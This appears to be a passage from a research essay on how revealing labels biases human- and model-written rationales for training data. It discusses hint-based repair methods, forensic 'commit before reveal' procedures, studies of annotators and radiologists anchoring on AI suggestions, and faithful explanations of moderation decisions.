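| HEAL with all the data mixed together | 43.3% | 54.7% |
| HEAL | 54.0% | 58.9% |

The third row has the same sampling budget as HEAL, so it shows what the developer could have achieved by replacing the hinted attempts with answer-blind ones. HEAL did better even without its filter, and also when it didn't hold hinted rationales back until after the answer-blind ones. This is good evidence that hints can be worth using on problems a model almost never solves. Lee and colleagues' main experiment left out such problems.

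Zhang and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 judge 30 rationales of each kind. It found invalid reasoning or shortcuts in one of the answer-blind rationales, three of the filtered repairs and eight of the unfiltered repairs. Of 30 rationales that the filter rejected, 13 were acceptable. These samples are small, and a model judge can miss a subtle rationalisation. The method also needs a short answer that a program can check, so it would need substantial changes to work on stories.

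### Committing before the label is revealed

When people write the rationales, the developer can ask them for an answer and reasons before showing them the label. Similarly, in forensic science, Dror argues in *Biased and Biasing* (2025) that a fingerprint examiner should document the crime-scene print before seeing the suspect's, because an examiner who sees the suspect's first may look for its features in the evidence. *Toward better AFIS practice and process in the forensic fingerprint environment* describes a service that works this way, and warns that examiners tend to reason backward from the suspect's clearer print when the crime-scene print is poor.

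A stricter version, linear sequential unmasking, also limits changes after the reveal. *Cognitive and human factors in legal layperson decision making* explains that examiners must document any changes to their first analysis. Dror adds that willpower alone does not remove bias, so showing annotators the label and asking them to ignore it would not be enough.

For rationales, the procedure might work as follows.

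1. The annotator reads the case and records an answer with reasons.
2. The developer saves that version and reveals the label.
3. The annotator can revise the answer, defend it or report that the label looks wrong.
4. The developer stores any new reasons separately and marks them as label-conditioned.

If the first answer matches the label, the developer has a rationale written without knowledge of the label, and if not, a record of a disagreement that e-SNLI's method would have hidden. The first versions would also provide much of the missing evidence on how labels change what people write.

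In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) had 19 veterinary radiologists look for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Some saw an AI system's findings from the start, while others saw them only after recording their own. Those who committed to their own findings first agreed with the AI less often and took no longer.

But they rarely revised their diagnoses, and they were less likely to agree with the AI even when it was right. This was a drawback because the AI was more accurate than the radiologists overall. Annotators who commit first may likewise stick with a mistake after seeing a correct label. This matters less for training data, because the developer can still compare the first answer with the label and leave out the rationale if the two differ.

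How strongly a label influences annotators probably depends on who they are and what they are judging. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) reports that a language model's suggestions swayed crowdworkers on a deliberately ambiguous task, and leaves open whether experts would be swayed less. In *More Than Sum of Its Parts* (2026), a study of hate speech, annotators agreed about equally well with and without a model's hints (0.59 and 0.57 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). That is weak evidence that the hints did no harm, because annotators can agree just as often when a hint has led them all to the same mistake.

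### When the decision is already fixed

A developer can use label-conditioned text if the system's only job is to explain decisions that someone else has made, such as a moderator's removal of a post. The decision can be part of the input both in training and in use, so the student always has the label that the writer had. A writer who had not seen the decision might argue for leaving the post up.

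The explanation can still be unfaithful. If the system receives only the post and the word "removed", it may cite a rule that the moderator never considered. It should therefore also receive the moderator's notes or the rule the moderator applied, and it should be able to report that it found no good reason for the decision. Developers should also label stored explanations clearly, because someone may later use them to train a system that decides which posts to remove.
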